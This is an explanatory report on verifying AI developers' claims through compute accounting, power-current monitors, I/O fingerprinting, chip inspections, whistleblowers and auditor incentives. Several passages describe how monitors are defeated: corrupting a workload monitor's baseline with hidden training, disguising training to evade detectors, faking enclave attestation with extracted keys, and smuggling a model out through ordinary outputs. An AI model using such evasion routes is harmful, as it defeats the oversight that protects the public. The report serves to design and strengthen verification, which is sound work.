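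Proofs of training are also extremely slow. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training takes much longer than answering a question, often involves randomness, and needs orders of magnitude more calculation. Liang and colleagues compared their method with earlier systems, including zkPoT and Kaizen, two other proofs of training:

| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
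|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Training of a simple statistical model | 1,000 | 10 minutes, after an hour of commitment |
| ZKAudit | One training step of an image classifier | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes |
| Kaizen | One training step of an image classifier | 10.1 million | 15 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | One test of a finished language model | 1.1 billion | 53 seconds, after 2.3 minutes of commitment |

Kaizen would take nearly three years to prove 100,000 training steps one after another, even for a model thousands of times smaller than frontier models. Liang and colleagues save time by not proving anything about how the company trained the model.

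*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an older proposal, suggested that AI chips should occasionally record what they are training, without a cryptographic proof of the whole run. A large model's weights are spread over many chips. At random moments, software built into each chip would pause it, hash the weights in its memory and store the hash. The company would keep the weights themselves, along with a transcript of the training data, settings and intermediate checkpoints.

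Inspectors would later collect hashes from a sample of chips and ask the company to explain each one. Shavit thought it plausible that a company couldn't invent a false transcript leading to exactly the same weights, but treated this as an open research problem. Repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so verifiers would check only parts of the transcript. The proposal helps with completeness because the company has to explain whatever the sampled chips recorded, and its staff don't choose which moments those are.

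### How large a run could a company hide?

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) distinguishes compute accounting, which measures how much work chips did, from workload classification, which identifies the kind of work, such as training or answering customers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a company could combine the two to prove that its data centres were not used for a forbidden training run. The company would show that none of its verified work contributed to such a run, and that this work adds up to the data centres' full capacity.

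Suppose a company has 20,000 AI chips (accelerators) for 30 days:

- The chips have 20,000 × 24 × 30 = 14.4 million accelerator-hours available.
- The company accounts for 13.9 million, leaving 500,000 hours, or 3.5%, unexplained.
- If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the gap has room for 500,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴, or about 7 × 10²³ operations.

By Shavit's figures, training took about 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 and about 6 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model. The gap is large enough to hide either run, but about 140 times too small to hide a run of 10²⁶ operations. An auditor could therefore rule out a run of 10²⁶ on these chips in that month, but not one the size of GPT-3's or Chinchilla's.

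The auditor can shrink the gap by confirming what the chips did in the missing hours. If repair records and independent power readings show that the chips were idle for 400,000 of those hours, the largest run that could fit in the remaining hours falls to about 1.4 × 10²³ operations. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. An unexplained gap that the company won't let anyone investigate should likewise count against it.

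The number of operations that fit in the gap also depends on the assumed chip speed. Shavit used 10¹⁵ operations a second for an Nvidia H100, the chip's rated peak. At that speed the original gap has room for 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, two and a half times the earlier figure. An auditor who wants a safe limit should therefore use the highest speed the chips could plausibly reach. The company could also save a hidden model at the end of one month and continue training it the next. Over twelve months, even at the original speed, the gaps add up to about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

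Errors in the declared work can matter even more than the gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that companies often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run declared as 10²⁵ operations might therefore have used 1.5 × 10²⁵, a difference seven times the gap in the example. If the auditor accepts without checking that the chips were busy with the declared run, a company could exaggerate how much repetition it needed and hide other work in the extra time. Rerunning samples of the declared work on trusted computers would show how long it actually takes.

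Compute accounting is also much better at ruling out large training runs than other dangerous activities. Fine-tuning a finished model to remove its refusals takes relatively little computing power. A company can also secretly use a model it already has without any further training. If each chip can generate 2,000 tokens a second, the missing 500,000 chip-hours are enough to generate 3.6 trillion tokens.

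### Measuring chips and cables from outside

A verifier can measure the electric current that a chip draws instead of relying on the company's own logs. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A statistical model learned the patterns of the declared work, which was answering questions with a language model and standing idle, and then flagged anything different.

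During a day of monitoring, the model detected all 188 periods in which Kimpson had hidden training among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds of their start. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. An alarm shows only that the chip is doing something undeclared, so the verifier has to investigate further to learn what.

Unlike earlier detectors, the method doesn't need examples of hidden training to learn from. Gargiulo and Kulp's (2026) detector identified training with 97% accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari's (2026) reached 98%. But when training was disguised in some ways the detectors hadn't learned, detection fell to 48–88% in the first study and 43% in the second. Gargiulo and Kulp recovered most of their loss with an additional test.

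Kimpson's method depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If inspectors forget to record one kind of legitimate work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, so they notice the omission. If the company secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may learn to ignore training and raise no alarm when it happens later. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 samples of declared work made the monitor miss one kind of hidden run completely.

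If the monitor raises no alarm, the company may therefore be honest or the monitor may be broken. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recording, repeat it over several days, and test the monitor by running training themselves. They have to disguise that training as a company might, because the corrupted monitor still caught undisguised training. The experiment used a model of only 168 million parameters on one chip, whereas frontier training uses thousands of chips at once.

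A verifier can also monitor the cables that carry data into and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes all of this data and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a dedicated optical fibre. Optical components let light through in only one direction, so the company can see what leaves but can't interfere with it. The company keeps the underlying data and has to produce it on request.

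The company doesn't choose which messages the device hashes, so it can't leave one out. If it gives false explanations for a share p of the records, a verifier who checks k records at random finds at least one false explanation with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 checks, that probability is 96% if 0.1% of the explanations are false, and 0.3% if one in a million is false.

Neither side has to trust the other's equipment, because each receives a copy of the signals and can check that the device works as agreed. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to its own number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither controls the result.

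Some hidden communication could still get through. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a very large data centre could hide enough data in the model's ordinary answers to smuggle out another model in a few days. Making the model's calculations exactly repeatable would close much of this channel. The design assumes that guards and inspections have closed every other route out of the building. The company could still run a hidden model inside, but it would be harder to get the results out. Nobody had built the device when the proposal appeared in June 2026, though Cankaya and colleagues expected that a small team of engineers could produce a demonstration in only a few months.

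### When the suspect owns the hardware

Enclaves have a serious weakness in an audit because someone with physical access to the server may be able to defeat them. Academic researchers showed this in 2025 for enclaves from several major chip makers, in some cases using inexpensive equipment attached to the memory. Some of the researchers extracted the secret keys used for hardware attestation. An attacker with such a key can sign a statement that an enclave is running the approved software when it isn't.

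A customer who rents computers from a cloud provider may reasonably accept this risk, since the provider guards its buildings and has little reason to attack its own machines. But a company being audited often owns the servers and can spend as long with them as it likes. Schnabl and colleagues assumed that memory encryption would stop physical attackers when they designed their system, so these attacks undermine an important part of its protection against a dishonest company. The enclave can still prevent honest mistakes, such as serving the wrong version of a model.

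Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from different makers, so that a company would have to defeat all of them to fake the result. But using more enclaves weakens confidentiality, because an attacker can steal the model or the test questions by breaking any one of them.

Shavit had already warned in 2023 that someone with unlimited access to a chip could defeat its attestation. He proposed inspecting a random sample of chips for tampering, either on site or at a neutral location. Inspectors would check the serial number to confirm that the company still had the chip, read the stored hashes and look for damage. He argued that most hardware attacks damage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide. But attacks through the memory may leave the chip intact, so inspectors would also need to check the rest of the server and any seals on it.

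In the 20,000-chip example, a hidden run that used all 500,000 missing hours would keep about 694 chips, or 3.5%, busy for the whole month. Shavit assumed that each chip would record its weights about once every ten days, which gives a 95% chance of at least one record in a month. Each chip that inspectors pick therefore has about a 3.3% chance of holding evidence of the run. Inspectors would need to sample 69 chips to have a 90% chance of finding at least one with evidence (1 − 0.967⁶⁹ ≈ 0.90). For a run a tenth as large, they would need about 700.

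Inspecting a few dozen chips a month seems manageable for one company. Shavit also estimated that catching a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere among ten million chips worldwide would require checking about 232,000 chips a year, which would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. More checks would be needed as chips became faster, because a hidden run would use fewer of them.

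Sampling works only if inspectors know about all the chips. Shavit proposed tracking them from the few factories that make them. Chips that companies bought before tracking began, or that smugglers diverted, would be missing from the resulting list. To find those, inspectors would need other kinds of evidence, such as site visits and whistleblowers.

The chip's manufacturer may also be untrustworthy, particularly when the parties are rival states. Even taking sample chips apart, as auditors would at AAL-4, may not show that the chips can be trusted. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single way of checking chip design and manufacture is sufficient against a highly capable attacker. This is one reason to put monitoring equipment outside the chips. Another is that some external devices could work with the chips companies already have.

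### Showing enough without showing too much

Arms control negotiators have long faced a trade-off between transparency and security. A state has to reveal enough about its weapons for others to verify that it is keeping an agreement, but the same information could help a rival copy or attack those weapons, so the state won't accept inspections that reveal too much.

Nuclear inspectors can sometimes compare a warhead with a reference warhead, called a template, without learning its design. Kimpson points out that the hard part is showing that the template is authentic. It is also hard to show that a recording of declared AI work is authentic.

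Transparency can be even riskier for an AI company than for a country that lets foreign inspectors see its missiles, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Even a summary of how a company uses its chips could help a competitor. Anthropic gave a similar reason for removing much of the evidence from METR's October 2026 assessment.

Cryptography reduces this conflict, but its most private methods are among the most limited. A zero-knowledge proof hides a model's weights, but has only been practical for narrow questions about fairly small models. Enclaves handle a wider range of tests, but have the weaknesses described above. Rerunning a company's work on another computer can answer many more questions, but that computer has to hold some of the company's most valuable secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests doing this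 on small clusters that both sides help to guard, and that would release only the agreed conclusions.

Monitoring equipment could also give too much power to whoever controls it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that some ways of verifying chip use could enable far-reaching surveillance and control. It suggests designs in which information flows only when the chip's owner volunteers it. This protects the owner, but an owner with something to hide may volunteer nothing, so an agreement would have to treat refusal as a violation or at least a reason to investigate. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and require several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips.

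### How far away are treaty-grade methods?

AAL-4 is supposed to provide evidence that rival governments could rely on. Baker and colleagues divide this task into four questions:

- Did the declared work happen as described?
- Do the declared models have the required properties?
- Does the declared work account for all the known data centres?
- Are there any unknown data centres?

Hashes, proofs and enclaves mainly help answer the first two questions, while compute accounting, current sensors and network devices help answer the third. The fourth would remain unanswered even if the other three were answered perfectly.

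Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices on the network, and sensors for signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer would ideally be able to verify compliance alone, so that the system still works if one fails.

Several imperfect methods can be reliable together if their failures are independent. Three methods that each have a 70% chance of catching a violation would together have a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³). But a company that secretly controls a building might be able to defeat the sensors, network device and enclaves inside it at once. The combined chance could then be little better than 70%.

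In 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that a determined cheater could probably get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. The work described here has since made several of the ideas more concrete, but mostly in small experiments. By late 2026, the sensor had worked on one chip, the largest language model in the cryptographic estimates had 13 billion parameters, and the network device was still a design. At a frontier company, these tools would have to work together across many thousands of chips while specialists tried to defeat them.

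The forecast that AAL-4 might become feasible in late 2027 now looks optimistic for a complete system, though companies could start using parts of it much earlier. Publishing hashes of audited models and keeping tamper-evident logs requires no new science. Compute accounting could begin with rough totals and become more precise as sensors improve. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programs and interviews could also provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. An employee may know about an unlisted data centre that chips and sensors could miss.

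## How do inspections, interviews and whistleblowers uncover deception?

A company that hides a project has to keep its documents, logs, test results and staff statements consistent with one another, so auditors can look for contradictions. Most methods for finding them are old, and many need no more than AAL-2 access.

### Comparing sources that should agree

Suppose a system card reports that a new model failed all ten tasks in a hacking test, and that managers released it for that reason. The auditor can begin by comparing the system card with the internal test report. Brundage and colleagues list comparing public and private documents as one safeguard against omission. If the internal report covers 14 tasks, the company has to explain what happened to the other four.

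The auditor can also read samples of the company's logs, provided the company can't predict which ones. If staff know that auditors always read the logs from release week, they only have to clean up that week's entries. The company should therefore commit to the contents of the whole log before the auditor draws entries at random.

What an auditor can find also depends on which records they sample from. An accountant who picks a sale from the books and looks for its delivery note checks that recorded sales happened. To find sales missing from the books, the accountant must start with the delivery notes and look for the matching sales in the books. Similarly, an auditor who samples from the company's list of tests won't find a test that staff left off it. The auditor could instead pick a random hour and a random group of chips and ask what was running, or pick a meeting from a manager's calendar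 and ask which results people discussed.

Rerunning some of a company's tests can expose false scores. If the company reports 40 results and has falsified four of them, an auditor who reruns ten at random has a 70% chance of including at least one false result. Rerunning 20 raises this to 95%. The auditor has to allow for ordinary variation between runs, and a rerun can't reveal a result that the company never reported.

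Finally, the auditor can interview several people separately about the same decision, asking, for example, what the test showed, who objected to the release and what changed before managers approved it. Honest people forget dates and disagree about motives, so small differences mean little, and identical phrasing in five interviews may be more suspicious. But if only one engineer remembers a second hacking test, the auditor can look for it in the logs. This works even if the evaluators can't freely publish what the engineer told them, as at OpenAI.

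The auditor should choose whom to interview, and former employees are worth including. METR had interviewed only one person when it published its 2025 review of Anthropic, so it had no second account to compare with the first.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the US aviation regulator relied on some Boeing employees to check aircraft on its behalf. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39% of these employees perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns.

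### When a company refuses access

If refusing access carries no penalty, a company with something to hide will do better by refusing than by handing over the evidence. Under adverse inference, an unjustified refusal counts against the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this rule for AI audits and cite two auditing standards as precedents, the international ISA 705 and the American AS 3105.

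Under these standards, an auditor who can't get enough evidence has to qualify their opinion, or give no opinion if the missing evidence could affect the accounts as a whole. Under the American standard, auditors should also ordinarily give no opinion when the client has significantly restricted the audit.

An auditor's refusal to give an opinion is weaker than a full adverse inference, because the auditor hasn't concluded that the accounts are false. That conclusion requires positive evidence of a serious error. American federal judges can go further and presume that electronic evidence was unfavourable if one side intentionally destroyed it to keep it from the other.

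A refusal is stronger evidence of a hidden violation when honest companies rarely refuse. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a company is hiding a violation. A company that is hiding one would refuse a request 80% of the time, and an honest company would refuse it 10% of the time. After a refusal, the auditor should raise the estimate to 47%. But if honest companies would refuse 40% of the time because the request touches on valuable trade secrets, the estimate should rise to only 18%.

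The auditor can therefore learn more by offering a way around the company's objection, such as reading the documents on the company's own laptop. If the company refuses this too, there are fewer innocent explanations for the refusal. Brundage and colleagues also want a fair process for settling such disputes, since some of the auditor's requests will be unreasonable.

### Why surprise matters

A company that knows when inspectors are coming can stop a violation before the visit and resume it afterwards. If it does, even a thorough annual visit that is announced in advance will find nothing.

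Suppose instead that visits come at random at an average rate v, and that each has a probability p of finding a violation that is under way. During a violation of length d, the expected number of visits that would find it is vpd. The chance that at least one does is

1 − exp(−vpd)

With six visits a year and p = 1, inspectors have a 63% chance of finding a 60-day violation. The table shows how this changes with the length of the violation, the thoroughness of the visits and their number:

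| Length of the violation | 6 visits a year, p = 1 | 6 visits a year, p = 0.5 | 12 visits a year, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% | 6% | 21% |
| 30 days | 39% | 22% | 63% |
| 60 days | 63% | 39% | 86% |
| 180 days | 95% | 77% | over 99% |

Randomly timed visits can miss a violation that evenly spaced visits would catch. Six evenly spaced visits, about 61 days apart, would almost certainly catch a 60-day violation by a company that ignored the schedule. But a company that knew the schedule could start the violation just after one visit and finish it just before the next.

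The formula assumes that each visit has a fresh chance of success. If inspectors don't know that a building exists, p is zero for every visit, and more visits won't help.

Drug inspections offer some evidence that surprise inspections find more problems. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration began a trial in India in which it largely stopped warning factories weeks ahead. Katherine Eban reports in her book *Bottle of Lies* that the share of inspections with the most serious findings rose by almost 60%. One would expect such an increase if factories had been preparing for visits, but the trial was not a controlled experiment, and inspectors may have become stricter at the same time.

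Inspectors who work on site permanently can still make unannounced checks. American nuclear power plants have resident inspectors, and plant staff are not allowed to tell their colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Evaluators embedded in an AI company could, without warning, join a meeting or ask to see live logs.

### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the longest experience of inspecting organisations that might be deceiving it. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to build them and declare their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors then check that none of it has gone missing.

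Iraq had joined the treaty, and before 1991 inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In November 1990 they correctly found that all the declared reactor fuel was in place. But Iraq also had a large secret program to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors didn't enter, and was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Tarmiya.

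Inspectors uncovered the program only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. A defector's information helped them know what to look for. In June 1991, Iraqi guards kept a team out of a military site near Fallujah, but the inspectors photographed trucks leaving with enrichment equipment while Iraqis fired warning shots.

Iraq admitted more in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programs, defected to Jordan. It said that in 1990 it had begun a crash program to extract the uranium from its declared reactor fuel and make a bomb with it. The plan depended on the inspections being periodic, because Iraq could have removed the fuel after one visit and used it before anyone noticed.

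The IAEA distinguishes between the correctness and completeness of a declaration. Its agreement with Iraq covered all nuclear material in the country, but routine inspections mostly checked the material Iraq had declared, at agreed points within declared sites. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but only if it had some reason to suspect a particular place.

Physical evidence soon supplied that reason in North Korea. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors took samples from its equipment, and chemical analysis indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. The IAEA asked to inspect two sites it suspected held the waste, and North Korea refused. In April 1993 the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council, without first having to prove where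 any hidden plutonium was.

The IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that countries can adopt alongside the original one, in 1997. It made three important changes:

- Countries declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, related research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site.
- Inspectors can visit any place on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also visit other places to resolve a question.
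- They can take environmental samples at the places they visit, which may reveal undeclared work.

Under these rules, Iraq would have found it much harder to hide enrichment research in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspectors would probably still have needed a tip or satellite pictures to find the undeclared plant at Tarmiya. The protocol is also voluntary. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but North Korea never did, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

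### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear material is hard to hide because it has mass, gives off radiation and leaves particles that inspectors may detect years later. An AI model is easier to hide because a company can copy it to another building over a cable and delete the original, and a visitor would see no difference. Although two hours' notice of an inspection gives very little time to dismantle an enrichment plant, it gives a company plenty of time to delete a model file.

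The IAEA can also measure how much nuclear material is missing. It treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb and plans its inspections to detect a loss of that size in time. Counting copies of an AI model would be pointless, since one hidden copy can be used to make any number of others. AI chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear material because inspectors can count them and use compute accounting to look for computation that is unaccounted for. But the same chips can run a permitted model or a forbidden one, and inspectors can't tell which by looking at the racks.

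Inspectors who make a surprise visit to a data centre have to capture digital evidence before anyone can change it. They could arrange for hashes of the chips' memory and copies of the latest logs to go to a protected store the moment they arrive, then spend the following days asking the company to explain this evidence. If they have to wait for an employee to find the right password, they may lose most of the benefit of surprise.

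AI companies should be easier to inspect than states in some respects. A government can compel a company to admit inspectors and punish it for destroying evidence, whereas the IAEA could not force its way into North Korea's waste sites. Employees can also usually quit and talk to the authorities at far less personal risk than an Iraqi weapons scientist faced, though they may still lose their careers.

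### What insiders can reveal

An employee may know that a manager gave an instruction in person, that a team ran a test on a machine outside the logging system, or that the company rents chips through another firm. Auditors could examine everything the company gave them and find no sign of any of this. Insiders can also explain intent. Road tests showed that Volkswagen's cars emitted too much pollution, but not why. Against supervisors' instructions, a Volkswagen employee told California's regulators in August 2015 that the cars behaved differently during tests.

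Figures from other fields suggest that tips expose more fraud than audits do. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 1,921 cases for its 2024 report on occupational fraud. Tips exposed 43% of them, internal audits 14% and external audits 3%, and about half of the tips came from employees. However, most of these cases involved people stealing from their own employer, which has good reason to welcome a tip, unlike a company that is deceiving its auditors.

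Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied a closer equivalent in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Of 216 alleged frauds by large American companies, employees exposed 17% and auditors 10%. The gap is much smaller, but employees still exposed more, although they were not paid to look for fraud. Neither study includes undiscovered frauds, and the threat of an audit may have prevented others, so the figures don't show that tips can replace audits.

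In the second study, 82% of the employees whose names became known said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities for revealing fraud. Rewards seemed to make employees much more likely to come forward. In health care, where American law often pays people who expose fraud against the government, employees revealed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries.

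### Bounties and legal protection

Brundage and colleagues propose paying bounties at AAL-4 to people who reveal unaccounted computing power or theft. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They concluded that a government whistleblower program for AI would work better if it paid rewards, protected whistleblowers and accepted anonymous reports. It would also need enough staff and money, and should advise people who are still deciding whether to report. Because all the cases involve people who came forward, they offer less direct evidence about what keeps others silent.

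The best-known model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. It has paid out more than $2 billion. A percentage works badly if the penalties are small. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, limits fines to $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000. A senior researcher at a frontier company may earn more than that in a year and would also risk future jobs by reporting. An AI bounty would probably need to be a large fixed sum, paid only after inspectors had confirmed the report, so that false accusations earned nothing.

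Legal protection for whistleblowers had improved by late 2026 but still had large gaps. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that existing protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, although private companies build most of the leading models. Ordinary protections also tend to focus on illegal activity. In a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of frontier companies objected that many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated.

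SB 53 partly addresses this. Since January 2026 it has protected certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if nobody has broken the law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections apply only to staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a data-centre technician who noticed a hidden training run would have to rely on more general laws. SB 53 protects reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and certain people inside the company, but not reports to outside evaluators such as METR.

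The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblowing rules to people who report breaches of the Act. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill proposed in 2025, would protect AI workers who report serious security flaws or dangers.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 showed that employees who talk to evaluators can be in an uncertain position. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to a summary of the report in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

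Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the four-page letter that the three dismissed employees published on 8 October. They denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR, and denied telling The Information about concerns over how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, which were the subject of a September article. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors, and warned that the dismissal was making colleagues afraid to speak.

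Each gave a different account of the reason. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he was told he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and said he never shared the company's intellectual property. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the letter says he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

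OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that, according to OpenAI, they broke the rules more than once and the mishandling "went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group". That wording suggests that contact with the evaluators was at least part of the complaint, although Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR. In an internal memo, the company said that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

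Outsiders can't tell from this who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its specific allegations, though an employer may have fair reasons to keep personnel matters private. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee might break a confidentiality policy by telling an evaluator something important about safety. It is also unclear how far the fears in the letter about outside auditors were justified. NPR reports that OpenAI said it was still committed to bringing in outside auditors, and METR is part of the embedded program described earlier, but critics of that program consider its scope too narrow.

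Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees may conclude that talking to evaluators is dangerous, because they don't know what the three did wrong. A company could reduce this fear by stating in writing what staff may tell evaluators and promising not to punish them for it. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research is a partial solution, because it lets only approved employees speak freely.

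## Who appoints and pays the auditor, and what does the law require?

Auditors who find deception may have reasons to keep quiet about it. In most markets, the audited company chooses the auditor, pays the fee, and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. An AI company also controls access to its models. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need good relations with developers to see future models, so they may feel pressure to avoid findings that could end their access.

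Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $300,000 a year from a client and expects to keep that client for five years. If an unfavourable report carries a 60% chance of losing the client, it costs the auditor $900,000 on average. If there is only a 2% chance that anyone would discover a cover-up, an auditor who cared only about money would stay silent unless the penalty exceeded $45 million. If that chance were 20%, a penalty above $4.5 million would be enough.

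Most auditors also care about the truth and their reputation. But when companies can choose their auditor, strict auditors may lose business to lenient ones, even if nobody takes a bribe. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Many securities backed by risky mortgages got top ratings.

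### An experiment with pollution auditors in India

The best evidence that different incentives can make auditors more honest comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports.

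Regulators, auditors and factories agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors apparently saved money by skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system:

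| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Who checks the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of readings without warning |
| What accuracy earns | Nothing | From the second year, 52,500 rupees per audit for the most accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |

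The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors, typically about ten days later. To score an auditor, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the college's, and divided it by the standard deviation of the college's readings to make different pollutants comparable. They averaged the results for water and air. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants still under the existing system, which showed how honestly auditors ordinarily reported.

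Under the existing system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, which the regulator was less likely to notice than suspiciously low ones. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine airborne dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%.

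The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement wasn't just a result of getting better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

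The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, a factory can still pay them for a good report. If someone checks the work but factories choose the auditor, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, even a randomly assigned auditor has a reason to skip the measurements.

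### What AI auditing could borrow

The central pool and the fixed fee are the easiest parts to copy. Random assignment is harder because there are few AI evaluators. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions, and more volunteered for the new system than it needed. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. Perhaps only three or four organisations can test well for a particular risk, and conflicts of interest may rule some out.

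A company could then easily guess who its next auditor might be. But even a random draw between two evaluators would stop the company from choosing the more lenient one, and an evaluator that reported bad news would keep its chance of future work.

Repeating measurements is in some ways easier for AI than for pollution. A factory's emissions can change between visits, while a saved checkpoint stays the same, so a second team can run the same hacking tests on it. But many important findings are judgments, as in METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, so a second team might disagree in good faith. Paying evaluators for agreeing with each other could also encourage each team to give the answer it thinks the other expects.

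Bonuses for accuracy require a reliable way to tell who was right. One possibility is to plant faults, such as a hidden behaviour in a test model or a missing approval in a set of release records, and see whether the evaluators report them. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar approach, based on forensic laboratories, in which evaluators would get test cases mixed in with their ordinary work without knowing which were which.

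Gujarat's factories had a reason to respond to honest audits, because the regulator could fine them, close them or cut off their electricity. An AI company that receives an unfavourable report may face only bad publicity. The experiment suggests that better incentives would make AI audits more honest, but it is much weaker evidence that those audits would make AI companies safer without a regulator to act on them.

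### AEF-1 and its gaps

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, lets companies choose their evaluators but sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. The developer must not control the evaluator financially or organisationally, and payment must not depend on the result. Evaluators should choose their own methods, disclose conflicts of interest, and report limits on what they could see and publish. METR used the standard's checklist in its Frontier Risk Report, and in every model assessment SecureBio follows principles that expand on AEF-1.

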